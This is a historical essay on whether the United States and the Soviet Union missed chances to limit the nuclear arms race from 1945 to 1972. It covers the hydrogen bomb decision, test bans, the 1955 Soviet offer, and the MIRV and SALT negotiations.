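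Stalin had also committed himself to building the bomb before he saw any plan for international control. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country. The Americans were asking a lot of him, because an authority that controlled every mine would have taken over the uranium deposits his program depended on. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would find enough uranium, and most of the early supply came from Eastern Europe, mainly the Soviet zone of Germany.

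### What the advisers recommended in October 1949

The hydrogen bomb looked easier to stop, because nobody knew how to build one. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, some Americans wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon. On October 5 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort comparable to the one that produced the first atomic bombs. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller soon joined the campaign, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Galison and Bernstein stress that the first push came from scientists, with little help from industry or the weapons laboratories. This counts against the view that organizations that stood to gain from new weapons drove every step of the arms race.

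Strauss's proposal went to the General Advisory Committee, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of its nine members met in Washington at the end of October. They supported making more atomic bombs and developing smaller ones for the battlefield, but all eight hoped that the country could avoid developing the hydrogen bomb. Technical pessimism does not explain their position, since they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

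They objected mainly to its size. A bomb that powerful would be useful chiefly against large cities, and six of the eight warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide." They did not think the United States needed it even if the Soviet Union built one, since atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. In December one of the six, the physicist Lee DuBridge, estimated that a bomb with a thousand times the energy would destroy only about a hundred times the area. He thought about thirty atomic bombs would do just as well against any realistic target, and each hydrogen bomb would use up materials and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs.

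The six, led by Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally and hoped its example would influence others. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but made their renunciation depend on the Soviet response. They suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. If another country broke the pledge, they wrote, the United States would very probably detect the test and could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

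The committee did not explain itself very well. Galison and Bernstein point out that a conditional pledge implied that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviet Union made one, that the majority denied this need, and that neither group addressed the disagreement. Most members had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947 but did not say why they had changed their minds.

### A pledge without inspectors

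The Fermi-Rabi proposal avoided the worst problem with the 1946 plan because compliance could be checked without anyone entering the Soviet Union. The advisers thought a design could not be relied on until it had been exploded, and that it might take many tests to get one right. A few weeks before the proposal, an American aircraft over the North Pacific had picked up debris from the Soviet atomic test. A government could therefore work on a hydrogen bomb in secret for years, but the tests it needed for a reliable weapon would reveal the violation.

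Such a ban would have needed to define clearly what it prohibited. Scientists can use a little fusion to boost an atomic bomb, and the United States was already planning to test a boosted bomb in 1951. A ban on all fusion would have stopped that test, while a looser one could have led to disputes about whether a particular explosion came from a boosted bomb or a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet test of August 1953, only partly a fusion explosion, would have been a hard case. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, report that American scientists could tell from the fallout that it was not a true hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe chaired the group that analyzed the fallout.

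It is less clear how well the Soviet Union could have checked on the United States, because its methods of detecting distant tests were probably much poorer. But the United States would have had trouble hiding an explosion of several megatons, particularly from American newspapers.

### Seven minutes with Truman

Truman appointed three men to advise him: Acheson, by then secretary of state; Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb; and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who wanted it. They met as a group only twice. Acheson talked with Oppenheimer separately but was unconvinced. An associate remembered Acheson asking, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" This was a good objection to the majority's unconditional renunciation, but Fermi and Rabi had asked for Soviet restraint in return. No record shows that Acheson studied their proposal.

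The Joint Chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. By January 19, 1950, Truman had told Acheson that this made sense to him. On January 31, the three advisers recommended going ahead. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes, and he did not read the supporting analysis.

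Shortly afterward the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. On March 10 Truman secretly ordered preparations for production. The scientists still had no workable design. Within months, calculations showed that the design they had been counting on would fail, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a better approach until early 1951. An offer to Moscow in 1950 would therefore have delayed the program very little, especially as theoretical work could have continued under a ban on tests.

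### The option nobody put to the president

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, made the best-known case that this was a missed chance in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. He thought Truman chose correctly "on the issue as presented." Truman believed he had to choose between building the bomb and giving it up alone, and no president could have politically survived giving it up if the Soviet Union had then built one. Bundy complained that nobody had offered Truman another option. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear device, and used the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test to check compliance.

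He found several reasons why the idea got no further. The advisers respected the secrecy rules and went home after their meeting, while Strauss, Teller and their allies lobbied hard. Nobody seems to have asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. Truman's naval aide suggested that the three advisers draw on people such as Oppenheimer, Conant and George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning. They relied instead on a less independent staff, whose members kept to the agendas of their own agencies. Even Kennan did not know how many atomic bombs the country had.

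Bundy also thought that Oppenheimer's anger at the bomb's promoters had led him to take a weak position. On October 21 Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he opposed developing it at all. He attributed much of this change to Conant. Oppenheimer was the adviser best placed to argue for continued research together with an offer to Moscow, but he did not.

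The failure of the 1946 plan made such an offer harder to propose. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had worked on that plan and seen the Soviet Union reject it. In the autumn of 1949 Oppenheimer warned Kennan that a less binding proposal would cause too much argument inside the government to be approved before Truman decided. After three years of insisting on full international control, officials could easily have mistaken a pledge without inspectors for a retreat.

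The public might have accepted an offer. In opinion polls, 73 percent of Americans supported Truman's decision and 18 percent opposed it, but the country was almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68 percent wanted to try for international control before going ahead, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail.

Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his concern about public and congressional opinion, and his respect for Acheson. Bundy could agree, since he was writing about a test ban, an option that was never presented to Truman. But their judgment makes that option look more remote. The government could have proposed a ban, but the idea appeared only in a few sentences of a secret minority opinion, and nobody with regular access to the president was willing to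 argue for it.

### Bush's attempt to postpone the first test

By 1952 it was almost too late, since a ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if it came before the first successful test. That spring Acheson appointed a panel on arms control. Its members included Bush, Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. Bundy was its secretary, so he had taken part in the debate he later judged. The panel wanted to postpone the test planned for the autumn and seek an agreement with Moscow to ban all such tests.

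Bush took the case to Acheson. Acheson would not try to stop a program that had strong political support and now seemed likely to succeed, and nobody raised the idea with Truman. Galison and Bernstein write that Truman did try to delay the test for a few days, to keep it out of the presidential election, but the Commission's advisers thought even this would be too wasteful. Bundy instead remembers Truman rejecting a delay because he did not want politics to affect national security. The test went ahead three days before the vote.

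Bush defended his position in 1954, when he testified at the hearing that ended with the Commission revoking Oppenheimer's security clearance. He called the 1952 test "a turning point" and said a ban on tests would have been "self-policing", because everyone would have known immediately if a country broke it.

The timing now looks even more unfortunate than Bush knew. Stalin died in March 1953, six weeks after Eisenhower took office, so a delay of about five months would have left the question to new leaders on both sides, though nobody could have planned on that. By then the Soviet Union was only months from its August 1953 test, and its new leaders would have had to cancel the test or argue that the ban did not cover it.

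Another reason Bush and Oppenheimer wanted to wait was that the Soviet Union might learn something from the fallout. Bush had led the panel that reviewed the evidence from the first Soviet atomic test, and he knew how much debris could reveal. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the American test could have pointed Soviet scientists in the right direction. They tested a true hydrogen bomb three years later, which he said was about how long he would expect them to take with that help. Hirsch and Mathews acknowledge that they do not know whether this happened. Yulii Khariton, the scientific director of the Soviet weapons laboratory, later said that his colleagues had learned nothing useful from the debris.

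### York's estimate of the risk

Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for the Soviet Union to test first, it might never have had time to catch up. York checked this against the actual test dates. He imagined that the United States had given up the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but kept improving its atomic bombs, that the Soviet Union had ignored this restraint, and that the United States had started a crash program after the Soviet test of August 1953.

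| Event | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviet bomb partly using fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First large American hydrogen explosion | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
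| First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the United States would have tested its hydrogen bomb between two months before the Soviet Union and five months after. York thought this gap would not have mattered, because it usually took several years to go from a successful test to a large number of weapons. The United States would still have had its 500-kiloton bomb and far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

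York thought the Soviet Union would have taken longer to reach a much more powerful design if the American test had not shown its scientists that one was possible. This part of his estimate is less certain. According to the New York Review of Books review, Holloway found no sign of later leaks about the hydrogen bomb, and the information Fuchs had passed on was misleading. Soviet physicists may have been able to find the design on their own at about the same time. Even in York's worst case, which allows for this, the United States would still have been safe.

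Bundy found York's argument technically persuasive but politically unrealistic. Many Americans would have blamed the president for a Soviet lead of even a few months, however little it mattered militarily. That is a good reason to prefer a mutual ban to unilateral restraint, because if the Soviet Union had broken an agreement, the president could have pointed to the violation to justify resuming work.

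### What Stalin would have done

York's estimate suggests that the United States could safely have made an offer, but it does not show that Stalin would have accepted one. Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and became its most important designer, thought Stalin would have refused. In his memoirs, published in 1990, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have made them give it up. He believed they would have taken American restraint for a trick, or for stupidity or weakness.

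Sakharov knew the program from the inside and was a critic of the government when he wrote this. But he was a junior physicist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions. He was also discussing an American decision to abandon or suspend the work, which was closer to what Conant wanted than to a ban that each side could verify. Still, the suspicion he described would have applied to any American offer, and Stalin had already seen a trap in the 1946 plan. The scientists would not have held Stalin back either. In 1988 Sakharov recalled that he and his colleagues had thought their work "absolutely necessary" for a balance in the world.

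The timing of the Soviet decision leaves a little more room for doubt. Bethe (1950), in *The Hydrogen Bomb*, suggested that Truman's public announcement might have persuaded the Soviet Union to build the weapon, or to work harder on it. Soviet documents released after the Cold War show that Stalin's government ordered a major effort on February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after the announcement. But theoretical work had been going on since before the first Soviet atomic test, and nobody has found evidence of hesitation. Truman's announcement probably did more to make the Soviet program urgent than to bring it about.

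Stalin would also have had to decide whether a ban served his interests, since it would have preserved the large American lead in atomic bombs. Lawrence and Alvarez had warned in October 1949 that this lead was why Moscow would want the hydrogen bomb, as a way around a contest in numbers that it was losing. Bethe and DuBridge added that the United States had more to gain from a ban because it had more large cities near the sea, where they were easier to attack.

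On the other hand, a ban would have asked much less of Stalin than the 1946 plan had. He could have kept his mines, his secrecy and his atomic bombs, and his physicists could have gone on calculating. He might have signed for the propaganda value and planned to break the agreement once he had something to test. Even that could have been useful if it had delayed the first American test until after his death. York hoped for something similar, because he thought Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He still gave a lasting success "much less than an even chance."

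### How the two cases score

A lasting ban would have made some difference to the race. Hydrogen bombs produced the enormous growth in American megatonnage after 1954. They also made light warheads so powerful that early long-range missiles were worth building even though they often missed by miles. Without hydrogen bombs, both countries might have relied on bombers for longer. But Truman's large expansions of uranium and plutonium production did not depend on the hydrogen bomb, and thousands of fission bombs, some of up to half a megaton, could still have destroyed both countries. Bundy did not claim that a ban would have held permanently.

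| Test | International control, 1945–1946 | Ban on thermonuclear tests, 1949–1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Within leaders' reach | Yes. The United States made a formal offer, though Baruch made it harder to accept. | Partly. Two advisers suggested it in 1949 and a panel in 1952, but nobody took it to Truman. |
| Verifiable | Only with international control of mines and plants on Soviet soil. | Probably, by detecting tests, with some disputes over bombs that used a little fusion. |
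| Acceptable to Stalin | Almost certainly not. | Probably not, though the terms were much easier for him. |
| Would have changed what followed | Yes, completely, if it had lasted. | Yes, but the growth in atomic bombs would have continued. |

If a missed chance means an agreement the Soviet Union would probably have accepted and kept, neither international control nor the test ban qualifies, though the test ban comes closer. International control failed because of Stalin, and better American diplomacy in 1946 would probably not have saved it.

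York and Bundy made a more modest claim, which is easier to defend. An offer can be worth making even if the other side will probably refuse, as long as a refusal would do little harm. In 1950 the United States had a large lead in atomic bombs and no hydrogen bomb ready to test, so it could have made Stalin an offer and continued its research while it waited for an answer. By the autumn of 1952 it had a device ready in the Pacific, and even a few days' delay seemed unacceptable.

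## Could testing and multiple warheads have been stopped? 1955 to 1972

By the spring of 1955 the United States had tested a true hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union was a few months from testing its own. It was too late to prevent the weapon, but the two governments could still have limited their forces, stopped testing new designs, or agreed not to put several warheads on one missile. Each counts as a missed chance only if it meets the same criteria as the hydrogen bomb ban: the option was real, compliance could be checked, the rival would probably have agreed and kept its word, and the step would have had a real effect on the race.

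### The Soviet offer of May 10, 1955

In 1954 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada began meeting in a United Nations subcommittee on disarmament. The Western countries wanted large cuts in armies before any ban on nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban at once. The West relied on those weapons to offset the bigger Soviet army. That September the Soviet Union agreed to use a British and French plan for disarmament in stages as a basis for talks, according to an American chronology posted by the human rights group ICAAD. By February 1955 it had become inflexible again, one critical delegate recalled in a United Nations debate.

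Then on May 10 the Soviet delegate in London accepted much of the Western plan. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would each keep between 1 and 1.5 million troops, and Britain and France 650,000 each. The ban on nuclear weapons would start only after the countries had made three-quarters of their cuts. International inspectors would watch ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields for signs of a surprise attack, and nuclear tests would stop early in the process. The Soviet Union also wanted every country to close its bases abroad, which would have weakened the United States far more than any other country. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said the offer looked too good to be true.

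The United States had no answer ready. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that the council met on May 26 to discuss a review of disarmament policy by Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's new disarmament adviser. In June Eisenhower accepted advice to stop hydrogen bomb tests only as part of a comprehensive agreement, according to ICAAD's chronology. At the Geneva summit in July he made his own proposal, under which each country would give the other a plan of its military sites and let it photograph them from the air. Khrushchev called the proposal, known as Open Skies, spying.

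On September 6 Stassen told the subcommittee that the United States was placing a reservation on every position it had taken before Geneva. This in effect withdrew its earlier proposals, including the troop ceilings that the Soviet Union had just accepted. Some American officials were uncomfortable with this, and Lodge, in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, urged that Stassen be free to lift the reservation, particularly on conventional forces.

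Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argues from declassified American documents that the United States and the Soviet Union were close on the main terms in May 1955, but that the American government did not want an agreement. In his view the game was Deadlock. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least one country in a Deadlock would rather that both armed than that both held back. Concessions cannot solve a Deadlock because the reluctant side does not want the agreement they are meant to secure. He attributes the American preference to pressure for arms inside the government, not to a misreading of Soviet intentions.

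Others have seen the Soviet offer as propaganda, with good reason. The Soviet Union made it one day after NATO formally welcomed West Germany as a member, and the text opened with a call to end the Cold War. It soon appeared in New York as a twelve-page pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955). The proposal also conceded that no inspection system could reliably find bombs a country had already hidden. Even so, some wary observers took it seriously. An editorial in the American Catholic magazine *Commonweal* (1955) complained of Soviet "deviousness" but saw "considerable progress" toward a gradual plan with safeguards.

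The Soviet government probably meant part of its proposal. By Khrushchev's later figures, it cut its armed forces from about 5.8 million in 1955 to 3.6 million in 1958 without any treaty. He wanted the men for the economy, so a ceiling on troops would have required little sacrifice. Inspection was harder for him to accept. In his memoirs he said he had not wanted foreign inspectors traveling around the country because they would have discovered how weak it was.

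The complete plan therefore fails because it could not be verified, and probably also because the Soviet Union would not have complied. A smaller agreement on troop ceilings and a few inspection posts had better prospects, and Evangelista's evidence is a strong reason to blame Washington for not exploring one. Such an agreement would have done little to slow the nuclear race, though, since smaller armies might have made both governments depend even more on nuclear weapons.

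### Three years without tests

A ban on nuclear tests was a much more modest goal than general disarmament, and it had public support. The American Bravo test of March 1954 had dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat and on inhabited islands. Large explosions also threw radioactive debris into the upper atmosphere, and it fell around the world for years. The debris included strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium, so it passed from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones.

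At first the American government refused to separate testing from wider disarmament. According to the ICAAD chronology, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said in November 1955 that the United States would accept limits on tests only alongside safeguarded limits on the weapons themselves. The Soviet government said in mid-1956, according to the same chronology, that the two sides could settle the question of testing "independently" of wider disarmament. Separating the two issues was convenient for Moscow, since the United States had tested more and was about to test again, but it also made the problem simpler.

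Eisenhower changed his position in 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect most explosions of five kilotons or more. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31 while diplomats negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. Britain stopped too, and the pause lasted almost three years.

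Small underground explosions soon complicated the treaty negotiations. New American data showed that they were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could weaken the seismic signal several hundredfold by setting off the bomb in a huge cavity. Nobody had dug such a cavity for a secret test, and later experiments suggested a smaller effect, but opponents of a ban could now argue that the Soviet Union might cheat undetected.

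The moratorium had no inspectors and no legal force. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but he did not order any tests. France tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. In July 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again that autumn. When Sakharov sent him a note objecting, Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the guests at dinner.

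The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, in a series that included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. The United States resumed two weeks later. In 1962 the two countries set off about 175 nuclear explosions. The moratorium had shown that both sides could stop testing, but also that one side could secretly prepare a large test series while still negotiating.

### Seven inspections or three

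A complete test ban still seemed possible after the Cuban missile crisis. American negotiators had once wanted twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three, along with three unmanned stations to record earth tremors. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but Khrushchev refused to go above three. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept that number only because he understood that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had suggested it. Dean denied suggesting it.

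A hypothetical example shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that instruments record 70 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and that ten of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
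| 3 | 4% | 37% |
| 7 | 10% | 68% |

Neither number of inspections would have been likely to expose a single test, but a country usually needs a series of tests to develop a new weapon. Even if inspectors had chosen tremors at random, three inspections a year would have had about a 61 percent chance of exposing a program of ten tests a year within two years, and real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors. Three was probably enough to make cheating on a useful scale very risky. The two sides also never settled how large an area inspectors could search, so agreeing on five inspections would not have produced a treaty by itself.

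Domestic politics was a bigger obstacle. A treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs opposed a complete ban. Khrushchev had to contend with his own generals, and according to Time, the Soviet Union first accepted on-site inspection in a nuclear agreement in the mid-1970s, for peaceful nuclear explosions. The leaders could have agreed on a complete ban, and it would have been largely verifiable. Khrushchev may well have signed one with three inspections, but Kennedy probably could not have got it through the Senate.

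### Why the tests moved underground

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a ban they could verify without inspectors. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Moving tests underground greatly reduced fallout. A nuclear explosion deep underground melts the surrounding rock, which cools into a glass that traps most of the radioactive material, while the earth above and a plugged shaft hold in most of the gas. Some tests still leaked. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that in March 1974 the State Department handed the Soviet embassy a note about radioactive material that had drifted out of the country. France and China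 had not signed the treaty and kept testing in the open. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had produced most of the fallout, no longer did, and the amount of strontium-90 in milk fell within a few years.

Weapons development continued after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 because designers could learn most of what they needed from underground tests. They lowered a bomb down a shaft with instruments that recorded the first instants of the explosion before being destroyed. They could no longer test very large bombs or find out how a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere would affect radar, but they could still make warheads smaller and lighter. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

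The Joint Chiefs had supported the treaty on condition that the government keep up an active underground testing program. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that McNamara told the Senate the treaty could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The treaty also made it easier for the public to forget the arms race, since most people had worried more about fallout than about the number of warheads.

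A complete test ban in 1963 would have made it harder to put several warheads on a missile. The United States developed its new warheads for Minuteman III and Poseidon through underground tests. Without those tests, engineers would have had to use older designs, which were heavier for the same yield, and each missile would probably have carried fewer warheads.

### Why multiple warheads favor the attacker

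Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire all 1,000 to destroy 800. It then has no missiles left, and the other country has 200.

If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 200 missiles, which carry 2,000 warheads, and aim two at each silo. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The attack therefore destroys 960 of the 1,000 missiles in the silos.

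| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles fired | 1,000 | 200 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles destroyed | 800 | 960 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 0 | 800 |
| Victim's missiles left | 200 | 40 |

If each missile carries one warhead, each missile fired destroys an average of 0.8 enemy missiles, so the attacker uses up its missiles faster than it destroys the enemy's. If each carries ten, each missile fired destroys an average of 4.8. Both countries can see this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first, even if their forces are equal.

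The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which could have retaliated even if every silo had been empty. The victim in the example also waits for the warheads to land instead of launching on warning. Each warhead succeeds or fails independently, whereas in practice a missile failure would lose all ten of its warheads. The first explosion at a silo may also destroy or deflect the second warhead, an effect that planners call fratricide. In 1970, neither country's multiple warheads were accurate enough to have a 0.8 chance of destroying a hardened silo. Even in the example, the victim's last 40 missiles would still carry 400 warheads. McNamara had said that 400 warheads, although larger ones, would destroy a third of the Soviet population.

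With these omitted factors included, an actual attack looks much less attractive than it does in the table. Planners still worried about it, and in the late 1970s that worry helped to justify new weapons.

### The chance to stop in 1969

A ban on multiple warheads would have been much easier to verify than the earlier proposals, because satellites and radar could detect the test flights without any inspectors. But once a country had tested its system enough to trust it, nobody outside could tell whether a missile in a silo carried one warhead or several. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how the American government let the time for a verifiable ban pass.

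The State Department proposed a ban on testing new kinds of weapons, including MIRVs, in January 1967. The Joint Chiefs objected. In August 1968 the Johnson administration agreed on a position for arms talks that did not mention MIRVs, although the delegation's instructions allowed it to consider a Soviet proposal on them. The United States first tested MIRVs on August 16. Four days later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson had to postpone the talks. Nixon took another year to prepare for them.

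By June 1969 the United States had flight-tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles only seven times, and it planned 21 more tests over the following year. Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and head of the American delegation, wanted to act before those tests were finished. He proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by building no more ICBM launchers and banning MIRVs and ABM systems. The Soviet Union would end its missile build-up in exchange for the United States giving up the new technology in which it was ahead. Smith's agency calculated that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads on each of 400 large SS-9 missiles, giving it 3,200 warheads to aim at the Minuteman force.

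Two members of Kissinger's staff found the plan appealing. Defense Secretary Laird agreed in June that a MIRV ban would serve American interests, but had changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs' representative said that controlling such technology was "neither feasible nor desirable", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. Kissinger told Nixon that a moratorium on tests would limit his options, and Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviet Union.

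When the two delegations met in Helsinki in November, neither raised the subject. The Americans had orders not to. Smith thought the Soviet delegates might have been waiting for Congress to force the issue. Roland Timerbaev, one of those delegates, said in GBH's *Interview with Roland Timerbaev, 1986* (1986) that Moscow wanted a quick and realistic first agreement and more radical steps afterward. That may be another reason the Soviet delegates kept quiet.

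### Two proposals that neither side could accept

Pressure for a MIRV ban grew in Washington before the next round of talks, in Vienna in April 1970. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling on both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. Spiers (1970), at the State Department, argued in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban with very low ABM levels would best serve American security. Nixon asked for four options in March, but only one included such a ban, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. The White House did offer the Soviet Union a ban in April, and the Soviet Union proposed a different one in response.

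| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American terms would have let the United States keep making and stockpiling a weapon it had already tested, while barring the Soviet Union from starting tests. The Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union catch up on testing, but the United States would have had to trust that no factory was making MIRVs and that no silo contained one.

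An official American summary from May 1972, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), presents this as a dispute about verification. By its account, the United States wanted to limit the activities that were easiest to check, while the Soviet Union chose those nearly impossible to check without inspectors. This is a fair criticism of the Soviet proposal, but many American officials believed that a test ban did not require inspectors, and Nixon himself had treated the demand for them as something to trade. "If you give it away get something for it," he told his advisers in mid-1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

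Kieninger concludes that Kissinger added inspection and left out production to make sure the Soviet Union would refuse. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) lists further conditions, including inspection of Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites and the dismantling of early warning radars. It also quotes Kissinger writing in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration the "positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Kissinger joking that it was clever of the Soviets to suggest banning something the United States had and they did not.

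There is no comparable evidence about who wrote the Soviet proposal or why. It may have been just as insincere, or it may have been an opening bid from a government that was behind and wanted to keep the right to test.

Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, tried to find out whether Moscow would have accepted a ban. In GBH's *Interview with Raymond Garthoff, 1986* (1986), he recalled that the delegation had asked to add a ban on production to the American offer, and that Washington refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted a ban on tests, even though the United States had already tested and the Soviet Union had not. He was more cautious in a later interview for the National Security Archive, after the Soviet Union had broken up and its former negotiators could speak more freely. By then he thought that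 Soviet leaders had never made up their minds, because no American offer had forced them to.

His later view is the safer one. Nixon could have proposed a MIRV ban in 1969, the United States could have verified it, and it would have prevented most of the growth in long-range warheads over the following decade. It comes closer to being a missed chance than any other proposal since 1945, and the only reason not to call it one is that nobody knows whether Brezhnev would have agreed. The chance that he would agree shrank quickly, because the United States completed its main series of MIRV tests in the summer of 1970 and was already deploying the missiles by then.

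### Kissinger's regret

Kissinger told reporters at a background briefing in December 1974 that he wished he had thought more about "the implications of a MIRVed world" when he still had the choice (quoted in Arms Control Wonk). Five years later he told a Senate committee that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs.

In a 1983 essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he gave his reasons for going ahead. MIRVs were the only new offensive program that Congress was funding while the Soviet Union was quickly adding missiles. The administration doubted that Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. He also wrote that Soviet negotiators had ignored American hints about a ban.

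The argument about Congress is the strongest, because opposition to the Vietnam War had made new weapons hard to fund. The other two are weaker. In July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum explaining how Soviet MIRVs could one day endanger American ICBMs, as Arms Control Wonk points out. And if the administration had wanted to discuss a ban, it could have told its delegation to raise the subject instead of hinting at it.

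By 1973 Kissinger was trying to undo the decision. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* (Kissinger, 1973) listed several options for limiting Soviet MIRVs, including one that would have let the United States keep its MIRVs on land-based missiles while the Soviet Union got none. In May Kissinger presented a version of this to Brezhnev, who flatly rejected it. In August Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", according to Kieninger. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers with multiple warheads, more than either country had at the time.

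### What the agreements of 1972 limited

The first SALT talks produced two important agreements. In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defenses. Each could have one site to protect its capital and another to protect a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site per country. The treaty prevented most of the race in defenses that McNamara had predicted in 1966.

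The treaty could have gone further. Kissinger's panel of scientists had advised him in 1970 that a complete ban on ABM systems would be the cheapest, simplest and most stable choice. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, asked about such a ban. Smith wanted to make a formal offer at once, but Nixon stopped him.

The second agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, provided that each side retired older launchers as it added new ones. The agreement did not cover bombers, and it did not limit MIRVs or the total number of warheads, according to a Department of Defense history.

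The higher Soviet limits caused an outcry in Washington. Critics complained for years, as in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, that the agreements had not curbed the Soviet build-up. The agreements did not curb warheads, but they did more to restrain launchers, which the Soviet Union had been adding at 200 to 300 a year. The United States had more warheads despite its lower limits. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side.

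The two governments limited launchers because satellites could count them, but satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried. Once the number of silos was capped, the obvious way to get more weapons was to put more warheads on each missile. Gerard Smith had warned the National Security Council in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels."

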